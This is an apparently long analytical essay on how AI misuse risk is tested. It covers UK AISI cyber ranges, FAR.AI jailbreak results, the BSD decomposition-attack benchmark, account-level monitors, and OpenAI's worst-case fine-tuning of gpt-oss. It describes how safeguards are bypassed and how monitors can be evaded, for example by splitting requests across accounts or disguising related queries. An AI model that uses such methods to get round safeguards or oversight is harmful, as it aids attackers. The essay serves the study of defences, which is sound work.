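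In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, the 95% confidence interval for three successes is about 11% to 60%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for six. The newer Mythos Preview's improvement over the earlier version could therefore be partly luck.

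The latest results are less likely to be due to chance. In December 2026 AISI published tests on "Zero Energy", a better-defended network with no planted route for an attacker. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

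Zero Energy partly solves the problem of specifying a severe strategy. The testers had to choose a target and a goal but not a route, and both successful models found routes that nobody had planned. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also show that an earlier result can reveal little about the next model. A developer who relied on those failures would have judged this attack infeasible shortly before it became routine in the simulation.

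A real attacker would face obstacles that these simulations leave out. The Last Ones had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that the network was small, and that a configuration error let the models reach internal systems more easily than intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the network's design, cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports the centre's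 warning that the tests are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

AISI's runs therefore measure what a model could do for an attacker who has already got past its safeguards. They don't test how hard the safeguards are to get past, and for some models this takes very little effort.

### When the common attack is also the dangerous one

In *Security Stress Test* (2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The researchers then tried three ways of getting past the refusals, none of which needed much skill, and succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases in every area.

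The three methods would take an attacker an estimated 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest was a bypass that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked without changes. With a bypass, the model remained nearly as capable in biology, chemistry and coding, so attackers would lose little by using one.

This model would have scored perfectly on a suite of direct requests. But a suite designed around patient experts would have been needlessly complicated, because anyone willing to copy a public bypass could get the same answers, including help with the gravest harms. Testing this model with a public bypass takes little effort and covers both the common attacker and much of what the severe attacker would try.

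The result is better evidence about access to the answers than about eventual harm. "Low-skill" describes the methods, which FAR.AI's own researchers carried out. They didn't test whether a beginner could use the answers to do anything dangerous, and a skilled group would probably make much better use of them. The researchers also worked through DeepSeek's online service, where the company can still add filters or ban accounts, but it can't fix copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

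FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares what it would cost an attacker to reliably get past the safeguards of four leading models, and finds a difference of more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no general bypass for either below an estimated $14,000. That cost would deter most petty fraudsters but not a well-funded group. Testers therefore learn little about the most dangerous attackers from trying cheap attacks on these two models, and have to imitate those attackers separately.

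## A benchmark for misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests

A patient attacker may avoid a model's refusals by splitting a harmful task into smaller questions that each look innocent, asking them in separate conversations, and combining the answers elsewhere. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. GTG-1002's operators relied on a version of it when they gave Claude tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

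*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) turns this strategy into an automated test called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, or BSD. A stateful defence keeps a record of a user's earlier requests and judges each new request in light of them. The paper illustrates the threat with a fraud that OpenAI reported, in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used AI at each step, from the cover letter to the interview questions. A model can't refuse every request for a cover letter, and no single letter reveals the fraud.

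Their other example is the man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT separate questions about explosive targets, ammunition and the legality of fireworks. People usually ask chatbots one small question at a time, so this doesn't prove he was trying to avoid detection. But it suggests that someone with little skill may spread a harmful project over many requests without planning to, while a skilled group could do so deliberately and much more carefully.

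### Measuring what the strong model adds

The attacker in BSD has a strong model with safeguards, like most leading commercial models, and a weak model without them, such as a small open-weight model on the attacker's own computer. The weak model manages the task and gets the knowledge it lacks from the strong one. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) had already argued that testing models one by one is inadequate, because an attacker can give each part of a task to the model best suited to it.

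Brown and colleagues measure misuse uplift by subtraction:

uplift = (success rate with the strong model's help) − (success rate of the weak model alone)

If the weak model completes 25% of the harmful tasks alone and 50% with help, the uplift is 25 percentage points.

A question can only measure this uplift if it meets three conditions:

- weak, unguarded models can't answer it, so a correct answer is a sign of outside help;
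- guarded models refuse it when someone asks directly, so there is a safeguard to get around;
- a helpful-only model, meaning a version without trained refusals that testers use to see what it can do, can answer it, so the question isn't simply impossible.

Earlier benchmarks tended to fail one of the first two conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, without refusing. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fails the other condition because attackers can get many of the answers from a weak model and don't need a strong one. With a simple jailbreak (a prompt written to get past refusals), most of the weak models that Brown and colleagues tried scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks.

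### From 4,800 candidates to 50 questions

To find questions that met all three conditions, Brown and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones on the same topics. They started with 4,800 candidates in biology and applied three filters.

The first filter kept the questions on which GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 all chose the same answer, and left 4,042. These three models stood in for helpful-only models because they rarely refused. The second filter kept the questions that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused, and left 1,227. The third kept the questions that two weaker open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four of five runs, and left only 50 biology questions. The paper's main text gives 4,800 initial candidates, but its appendix describes three rounds of generation with 7,500 in total. On either count, about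 1% or fewer passed all three filters.

The last filter removed 96% of the questions that reached it. If the weak models had only been guessing, well over a third of the questions should have survived, so the models must have been able to answer many of them. An attacker didn't need a guarded model to answer most of the questions it refused. A test that only counts refusals would have treated all of these as successes for the safeguards.

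But the same filter makes mistakes in the answer key more likely to matter. Brown and colleagues took agreement among the three strong models as a sign that an answer was right, and no biologist set the correct answers. Suppose these models shared a wrong answer on 2% of the 1,227 questions, or about 25. A weak model that chose the true answer would be marked wrong, and the question would look suitably hard. Faulty questions would therefore pass the last filter more easily than sound ones, and a small error rate in the pool could become a large one in the final 50.

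Brown and colleagues have some evidence against the worst possibility, that most of BSD's answers are wrong. They ranked ten models by their scores on other biology tests, and the ranking agreed closely with the one on BSD (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement). For WMDP's biology questions, the correlation was only 0.11. BSD scores would be unlikely to follow biological ability so closely if most of the answers were wrong. Strong models can share mistakes, though, so a check by experts would be more convincing.

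### The average and the strongest strategy

The main experiment tested seven strategies on seven guarded models. The strategies were asking directly, four published jailbreaks, decomposition, and an improved version of decomposition. Each strategy could call the strong model at most 12 times per question. The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored close to random guessing when it worked alone, which is 25% on these four-choice questions.

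| Strong model | Direct request | Best of four jailbreaks | Better of two decompositions | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% | 20.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% | 31.5% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% | 48.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% | 82.5% |
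| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 82.9% |

GPT-5 has the lowest average, 11 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but its result for the strongest strategy is higher, at 50.6% compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 46.7%. The order also reverses between o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between the last two models in the table.

The average is misleading because an attacker doesn't pick a strategy at random. Someone who finds that jailbreaks fail on GPT-5 will try decomposition instead. Adding attacks that don't work also lowers the average, as Wang and colleagues warned about red-team scores. GPT-5's average of 20.5% is below the 25% an attacker could get by guessing, because a refused question counts as a failure. Someone judging by that average would conclude that GPT-5 doesn't help attackers, but the strongest strategy brings an uplift of about 26 points.

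The 3.9-point gap between the two models' maxima is too small to show that GPT-5 is less safe than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Brown and colleagues give margins of 2.2 and 2.5 points without defining them. If these are standard errors, the gap is only about 1.2 times its own standard error. With 50 questions, a score near 50% also has a 95% confidence interval of about 14 points on either side. The comparison is a little more precise than that because both models answered the same questions, but the most one can conclude is that GPT-5's clear lead on the average disappears against the strongest strategy.

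A maximum can also mislead. The highest of seven noisy scores tends to be slightly too high by chance. More seriously, testers can only take the maximum over strategies they thought to include. If the suite had contained the direct request and the four jailbreaks but no decomposition, GPT-5's maximum would have been 18.7% against Claude's 46.7%, and GPT-5 would have seemed much safer than Claude.

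A fixed list of attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is, because its developers can prepare for the list while a real attacker looks for whatever still works. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) examined defences against instructions hidden in the material an AI system reads. It found that defences with low failure rates on a fixed list failed in up to 50% of a smaller set of vulnerable cases once the attacks adapted.

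GPT-5's resistance to jailbreaks may also explain why decomposition stands out. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the smaller questions but only about 1% of the original ones. On WMDP questions, which models readily answer, decomposition gave worse results than asking directly. The gain on BSD therefore seems to come from avoiding refusals rather than from giving the model more steps to work with.

### When the attacker has a better model

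The uplift depends heavily on the attacker's own model. Brown and colleagues repeated the decomposition test with larger open-weight models in place of Qwen2.5-7B. With Qwen2.5-72B, the attacker answered 68% of the questions alone and 78% with GPT-5's help, an uplift of 10 points. With Qwen3-235B, the attacker answered 73% with or without GPT-5's help.

The attacker succeeds more often in both cases than in the main experiment, but GPT-5 contributes less to that success. A developer deciding whether to release GPT-5 would care mainly about the uplift, while a government worried about biological misuse would care at least as much about the 73%. Someone reading only the main result could easily miss this difference.

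The experiment with Llama-3.1-405B gave an uplift of 37 points, but this figure is harder to interpret. On its own, Llama answered only 34% of the questions, and Brown and colleagues say that refusals lowered its score. Retraining Llama to stop refusing would raise this baseline and probably reduce the uplift, so testers would have to remove the refusals first to make a fair comparison.

A benchmark of this kind goes out of date as models change. Open-weight models improve and can answer questions that were once too hard for them, and a list of attacks that worked on guarded models such as GPT-5 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker evidence about their successors. Testers would have to run the filters again with current models, and any new set of questions would make scores harder to compare over time.

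The questions are also a narrow sample of misuse. Picking the right answer from four is easier than knowing what to ask, and much easier than carrying out a plan. The uplift was smaller on the paper's 15 cybersecurity questions than on the biology ones, partly because models refused fewer of them to begin with.

### Later tests with newer models

Brown and colleagues released the questions only to approved researchers to limit misuse, which makes it harder for others to repeat the experiment. Later papers have tested the same strategy on different tasks, so they can support the general finding but not the particular percentages.

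In *Magnet* (August 2026), Isak and Dressman tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary weapon. They counted an attempt as successful if the combined answers met at least half the items on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% when the whole task came in one message, 26% when it was spread over several messages in one conversation, and 37.4% when it was spread over separate conversations.

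The averages hide large differences between models. Decomposition had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol provided none of the checklist items for the incendiary weapon in any setting. Isak and Dressman say they can't rank individual models from two goals and 20 attempts per setting. Still, it would be wrong to take GPT-5's result on BSD as a fixed property of guarded models.

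*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Agents given the whole task at once failed mostly by refusing, while those given it in parts rarely refused and failed mainly because they couldn't operate the tools. A weak model with no safeguards also failed, which suggests that these tasks, like BSD's, required a capable model. If incompetence is all that prevents the harm, a more capable model will make the harm more likely even if its safeguards are no worse.

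The clearest sign of uplift in cybersecurity comes from *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. They tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on difficult hacking exercises. It solved none of them alone in a standard setup, but solved 37% to 40% when it could delegate work to GPT-5.2 without revealing the goal. Part of the improvement may come from the setup, which was also more elaborate when GPT-5.2 was added.

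### Watching an account over time

If each request looks harmless, a defender has to look at several of them together. Brown and colleagues first tested how well a detector could do by judging each prompt separately. They used Llama Guard 3, an open-weight model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, and measured how often it rated a randomly chosen harmful prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 50%. The detector scored 71% for jailbreaks but only 60% for decomposition. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 89% and 76%.

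They then built a detector that monitors the whole account. For each user, it keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts so far and asks a model whether together they suggest misuse. An attacker could hide harmful prompts from a detector that read only the most recent ones by following them with ordinary questions. With the larger Llama-3-70B as the judge, keeping the most suspicious prompts raised the score from 71% to 86%. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 76% to 79%.

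An 86% score sounds reassuring until one looks at the false alarms. Brown and colleagues set the detectors to catch 90% of the harmful cases and varied how rare the harmful prompts were:

| Share of prompts that were harmful | Wrong flags, judging prompts one by one | Wrong flags, judging the account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 84.4% | 81.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 98.5% | 87.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 99.6% | 81.6% |

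The paper labels these figures false positive rates, but they are the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of innocent users whom the detector would flag. Watching the account helps a great deal when harmful prompts are rare, since about one flag in five or eight is right, compared with one in 70 or 250 without it. A company could have staff investigate such flags, but it couldn't reasonably ban every flagged user.

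The harmless prompts in this test came from WMDP, so the detector had to distinguish one set of questions about hazardous biology from another. Most users of a commercial model don't ask such questions and would be easier to recognize as harmless. But the test may be fairly realistic for biologists doing legitimate work, who would face most of the false alarms.

Isak and Dressman report much better figures for their own detector, also called Magnet. It ignores what users say they want and records which parts of a harmful project the model has already given them. It flags an account once the account has collected enough parts from a list that experts wrote beforehand. In 336 test scenarios, it caught 75.0% of attacks, while a detector that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6%. Their overall score for Magnet implies that about 95% of its flags were right.

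That precision depends on the unusually high share of attackers in the test. Assuming half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. On a service where one user in 10,000 was an attacker, only about one flag in 500 would be correct at the same error rates. The detector also can't recognise a project that the experts left off the list, so someone must still specify the severe attack in advance.

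*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on single conversations in which an AI agent carried out a task in parts. When allowed false alarms in up to 10% of harmless conversations, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful ones. Monitors that saw the earlier messages generally did better than the one that saw only the current message.

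But in only 14% to 50% of the harmful conversations, the first warning came after the agent's first harmful step and before it completed the task. Most of the other warnings came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A developer who blocked users at that point would sometimes be right about the person but have little evidence to justify the ban. One AI model wrote all the conversations, and Pramod and colleagues caution that good results are not evidence of performance against a deliberate adversary.

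### Attackers with many accounts

BSD's account-level detector and Magnet both rely on the attacker staying on one account. In their original paper, Brown and colleagues argue that changing accounts takes time and money, especially if the developer checks identities or payment details, and that it may itself look suspicious. These obstacles would discourage an amateur more than a group with a budget and six months, so the assumption fails for the attackers who matter most here.

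The follow-up addresses this with a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and gives the most suspicious groups to a language model, which decides whether they belong to one campaign. Brown and colleagues hid simulated hacking campaigns among harmless conversations and compared this monitor with a standard one that sees one conversation at a time. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests, even if the attacker had already received useful help.

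With ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns and wrongly blocked 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% and wrongly blocked 2.7%. With a hundred times as many, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the standard monitor caught 55%, and each wrongly blocked about 1.5% of harmless conversations. The new monitor did modestly better in both tests, but both monitors caught a smaller share of campaigns when harmful requests were rarer. With 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, wrongly blocking 1.5% means blocking about 400 harmless conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones.

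Six testers also attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see how it worked and how it had scored each attempt, which gave them better information than most real attackers would have. They managed to disguise related requests so that the monitor failed to group them, and the developers changed the design in response. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because testers reused variations of the same jailbreak on different accounts.

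This is a more demanding test than a fixed list of attacks. Brown and colleagues say the monitor doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker who works hard enough at disguise can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. The monitor also can't help with open-weight models that attackers run privately.

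## OpenAI's worst-case test of its open-weight model gpt-oss

The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor how attackers use it, stop them from removing its safeguards, or recall copies if it proves more dangerous than expected. Before releasing the model, the developer therefore has to judge what the most capable attacker could do with it once its safeguards are gone.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, but highly motivated attackers are a concern. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that closed models can also lose their safeguards if the developer lets customers fine-tune them, which means training a finished model further on new data. But a company that offers fine-tuning can check the training data or stop offering it. Some researchers are trying to build open models that resist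 harmful fine-tuning, though *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that such defences erode as training continues.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Developers of other recent open-weight models, according to the paper, had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker wouldn't use that version.

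### OpenAI as the attacker

Wallace and colleagues first described the attacker they would imitate, much as a nuclear regulator defines a design basis threat. This attacker understands machine learning, can collect specialised data, and has a computing budget of at least $1 million, but can't build a comparable model from scratch, since anyone who could would have little need for gpt-oss.

The researchers then acted as this attacker, using gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models OpenAI planned to release. They trained it to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate on them close to 0% without making it less capable. They trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release the resulting models.

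The danger threshold came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it would meaningfully improve novices' ability to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed models, as High in biology, and had judged another, o3, to be below High in both fields.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3 and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). For the biology tests, they used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker could get from it by bypassing its safeguards.

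### The scores and the decision to release

OpenAI ran four internal biology tests. The expert scores below come from Wallace and colleagues and from the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the description OpenAI published with the models.

| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
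| Obscure practical knowledge | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About equal |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a higher baseline | Below | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below | Below |

Wallace and colleagues report that gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the second test, but o3 ranks first in the model card. An unofficial summary, Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gives scores for the two tests of lab procedures of 28.2% and 25.7% for the retrained gpt-oss and 39.2% and 32.2% for o3. These figures are unconfirmed but fit the order in the table.

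In the first test, the released version of gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer, but the retrained version did better than the experts. Refusal rates therefore don't show what the model can do once someone retrains it. The next section covers the harder question of how much such answers would help someone cause harm.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues' summary that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 is therefore more accurate for their internal tests than for these external ones.

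Cybersecurity training made little difference. On professional-level hacking challenges, the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches too soon, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

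OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, as did evidence that the model would add little to what other open models could already do.

### What the argument assumes

OpenAI reasons that if a well-funded team of experts can't make the model dangerous enough to cross the threshold, weaker attackers can't either. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument, which claims that a system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. According to the paper, the argument's premises include that the test tasks are good proxies for the real danger, that training brings out whatever ability the model has, and that the testers are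 "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers.

OpenAI's team was probably better at training models than almost any attacker would be, but it was less clearly ahead in other respects. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was small and left out some skills, and that they gave the model only basic tools. OpenAI had also removed hazardous biological material from the model's original training data, and an attacker with enough computing power could train the model on such material.

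OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology training data was not reduced in the way gpt-oss's was, performed about as well as gpt-oss on general tests and no better on biology. Wallace and colleagues take this as a hint that attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing biology data. It also suggests that the filtering gave little protection in the first place. CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* tested models built specifically for biology and found that harmful knowledge can persist despite filtering and that common techniques can recover it. That finding may not carry over to a general language model like gpt-oss.

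A real attacker also has more time, because anyone who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 can keep it and apply methods that researchers publish later. OpenAI's best effort therefore sets a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, although the test was meant to find an upper bound. OpenAI calls its cybersecurity scores "lower bounds" because better tools or methods could raise them substantially.

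Clymer and colleagues question whether the training brought out everything the model could do. They consider a failure to learn by trial and error weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a failure to learn from worked examples, because the model may never have tried the right approach. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on trial and error. In cybersecurity they also tried worked examples and two ways of choosing among repeated attempts, and none of these raised the scores by more than four points. Because several methods gave similar results, the model is less likely to have a large hidden ability in cybersecurity, at least with the tools available at the time. Wallace and colleagues report no similar check with worked examples in biology.

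An attacker who can keep retrying could get more from the model than an ordinary score suggests, but only for some kinds of attack. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. They note that a well-resourced group might manage that many while privately searching public software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably expose it.

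The test also covered only attackers who use gpt-oss with web access and no other model. But in the follow-up experiment by Brown and colleagues described earlier, gpt-oss-120b did much better at hacking when it could delegate work to GPT-5.2. OpenAI could not have included GPT-5.2, a closed model, because it came out after gpt-oss.

Testing against strong attackers can miss risks from weaker ones, because weak attackers can use what stronger ones have made. People already share versions of open models with the refusals removed. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the result. A novice who downloaded that version would have a more capable model than they could have made themselves. OpenAI had not asked METR to consider developers with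 more resources than the attacker in its threat model.

### A comparison that moves

Wallace and colleagues also assessed the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, which is the danger it would add to what attackers already had. Absolute risk is the danger of the model considered alone. They gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company can do so little once the weights are public.

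How much danger gpt-oss adds depends on which other open models are available at the time, so it can fall even if gpt-oss doesn't change. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the study, and OpenAI says they were advanced enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly improved on the best open models in biology.

gpt-oss probably added even less to attackers' abilities than the comparison suggested, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models or give them the same tools. Those models' worst-case abilities were therefore likely higher than their scores. But this would also mean that attackers already had more dangerous models than the test showed, so the absolute risk would be higher too.

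Several small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. As an invented example, suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60% on some test, and the best open model scores 45%. Five developers then release models in turn, each scoring 3 points higher than the last. Each release adds little, so a limit on marginal risk alone would stop none of them, yet the fifth model reaches 60%. Wallace and colleagues warn against this outcome and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

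### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods before the release. METR published an account of its part in October 2025. For the review, it saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and test transcripts. The draft's preliminary results came from a retrained o4-mini, so METR gave its advice before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

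METR's review was narrow: it could suggest additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous abilities, but only those OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says that it removed a reference to differences between the paper's draft and final versions at OpenAI's request, but that the approval process did not change its conclusions.

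METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the test on published lab procedures, because o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. OpenAI's decision on whether to class a model as High could therefore depend heavily on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

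OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on more tasks like those in ProtocolQA, described its assumed attacker more clearly, and showed how much of each result was due to refusals. After the outside reviews, it added the test on unpublished lab procedures, whose answers the models couldn't have found online. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered urgent.

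METR made six urgent recommendations and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of them fully and the sixth only in part. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High, with reasons. OpenAI told METR that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It didn't say what the thresholds were, how it had chosen them, or how it had registered them in advance.

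Outsiders therefore cannot check the central claim. They can see that the retrained gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but they have to take OpenAI's word that o3 was below High, and METR describes o3 as close to that threshold. The NRC has an obvious reason to keep the details of its design basis threat secret, but OpenAI's reason for withholding the pass mark on a biology test is less clear, because it is harder to see how that number would help a terrorist.

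### How wide a margin is enough

Clymer and colleagues address the lower-bound problem by proposing that developers demonstrate a margin of safety. A developer can't prove that no attacker will do better than its testers, but it can try to show that an attacker would have to do far better to cause real harm. The testers give the model parts of the dangerous task, or easier versions of it, to see how far it gets. The margin is the gap between the hardest version the model can manage and the version that would do real harm.

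The developer of a closed model can accept a narrower margin if it watches for new methods and withdraws the model when those methods make it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues note that this requires keeping the weights secure. A developer who publishes the weights can't withdraw the model, so the margin has to cover every improvement attackers might make for as long as the model remains useful to them.

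By this standard, the evidence on gpt-oss is mixed. In cybersecurity, the model completed none of the five simulated networks, which suggests a wide margin. But a score of 0% doesn't show how wide, because a model scores zero whether it fails at the first step or the last. AISI's later tests gave more information about the margin because they also counted how many of the 32 steps a model completed.

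In biology, OpenAI used the 36.4% expert score on unpublished lab procedures as an indicative threshold. If Paper Notes' figure of 25.7% is right, the retrained gpt-oss was about 11 points short. The same summary gives 23.0% for the original model, so all of OpenAI's work raised the score by less than 3 points, and an attacker would need a further gain about four times as large to reach the threshold. But the test has only 52 questions, and a score near 25% has a 95% confidence interval of up to about 12 points on either side, so the gap is no larger than the measurement uncertainty.

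More questions would make the measurement more precise. A developer could also look at how much older open models have been improved since their release, and require a margin several times that improvement. Neither step would rule out a sudden advance, but both would give outsiders something to check.

### Open-weight models released in 2026

It remains unclear whether developers of the open-weight models released in 2026 ran comparable tests before publishing the models. Outsiders have tested some open-weight models, but mostly in less demanding ways. FAR.AI's researchers bypassed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards but did not try to make the model more capable. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and included two with their safeguards deliberately removed as a worst case. Its testers asked each question once, with no follow-ups and no retries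 after refusals, and describe all their figures as lower bounds.

These tests show whether a model will answer a dangerous question, but not how capable a funded group could make it. Independent researchers with enough money and expertise could run OpenAI's kind of test on any open-weight model, but they usually get the weights at the same time as attackers do. Only the developer, or someone it gives early access to, can run the test early enough for the result to prevent the release.

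The test may also become harder to pass. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace. A developer could then no longer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, so it would have to keep the weights private, find safeguards that survive retraining, or rely on defences outside the model, such as better protection against biological and cyber attacks.

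## Biological misuse, a severe threat with few precedents

OpenAI found that gpt-oss and rival models, when they did not refuse, could all answer written questions about every stage of creating a biological threat. It is much harder to find out whether such answers would help anyone succeed in a laboratory. Testers of biological misuse face four difficulties that are milder or absent in cybersecurity.

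Designers of biological benchmarks have few past attacks to study, whereas Google DeepMind's researchers could start from 12,000 recorded attempts to misuse AI in cyberattacks. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no such designer who has planned or carried out a biological attack. Designers therefore have to reason from past cases and general principles, while a real attacker may have stronger motives to look for a route that nobody expected.

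Written questions also don't measure practical skill. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) adds that multiple-choice tests poorly represent the open-ended problems an attacker faces.

No responsible tester can make a biological weapon to see whether a model's help was good enough, whereas AISI could let a model take over a simulated company network. Testers therefore need substitutes, which limit what they can test. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), for example, includes a biological design task only if existing laboratory measurements can supply the right answer. That makes the scoring safe and objective, but it excludes any threat that nobody has measured.

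The test itself can also be dangerous. A complete list of what an attacker has to do would be an excellent basis for a benchmark, but an attacker could also use it as a plan.

### From categories to questions

Ackerman and colleagues designed the Biothreat Benchmark Generation (BBG) framework to make the threat easier to specify. Their pilot version covers only bacterial threats. They argue that earlier benchmarks were long lists of unrelated questions, which can give a misleading score. For example, a score of 25% would understate the risk if the model's correct answers together explained how to complete one dangerous task.

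BBG instead links every test item to something an attacker would have to do:

| Level | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Category | A broad part of an attack, such as production or choosing a target | 9 |
| Element | A component of a category | 27 |
| Task | An activity that is necessary or helpful for an element | 117 |
| Query | A question an attacker might ask to complete a task | 1,361 |
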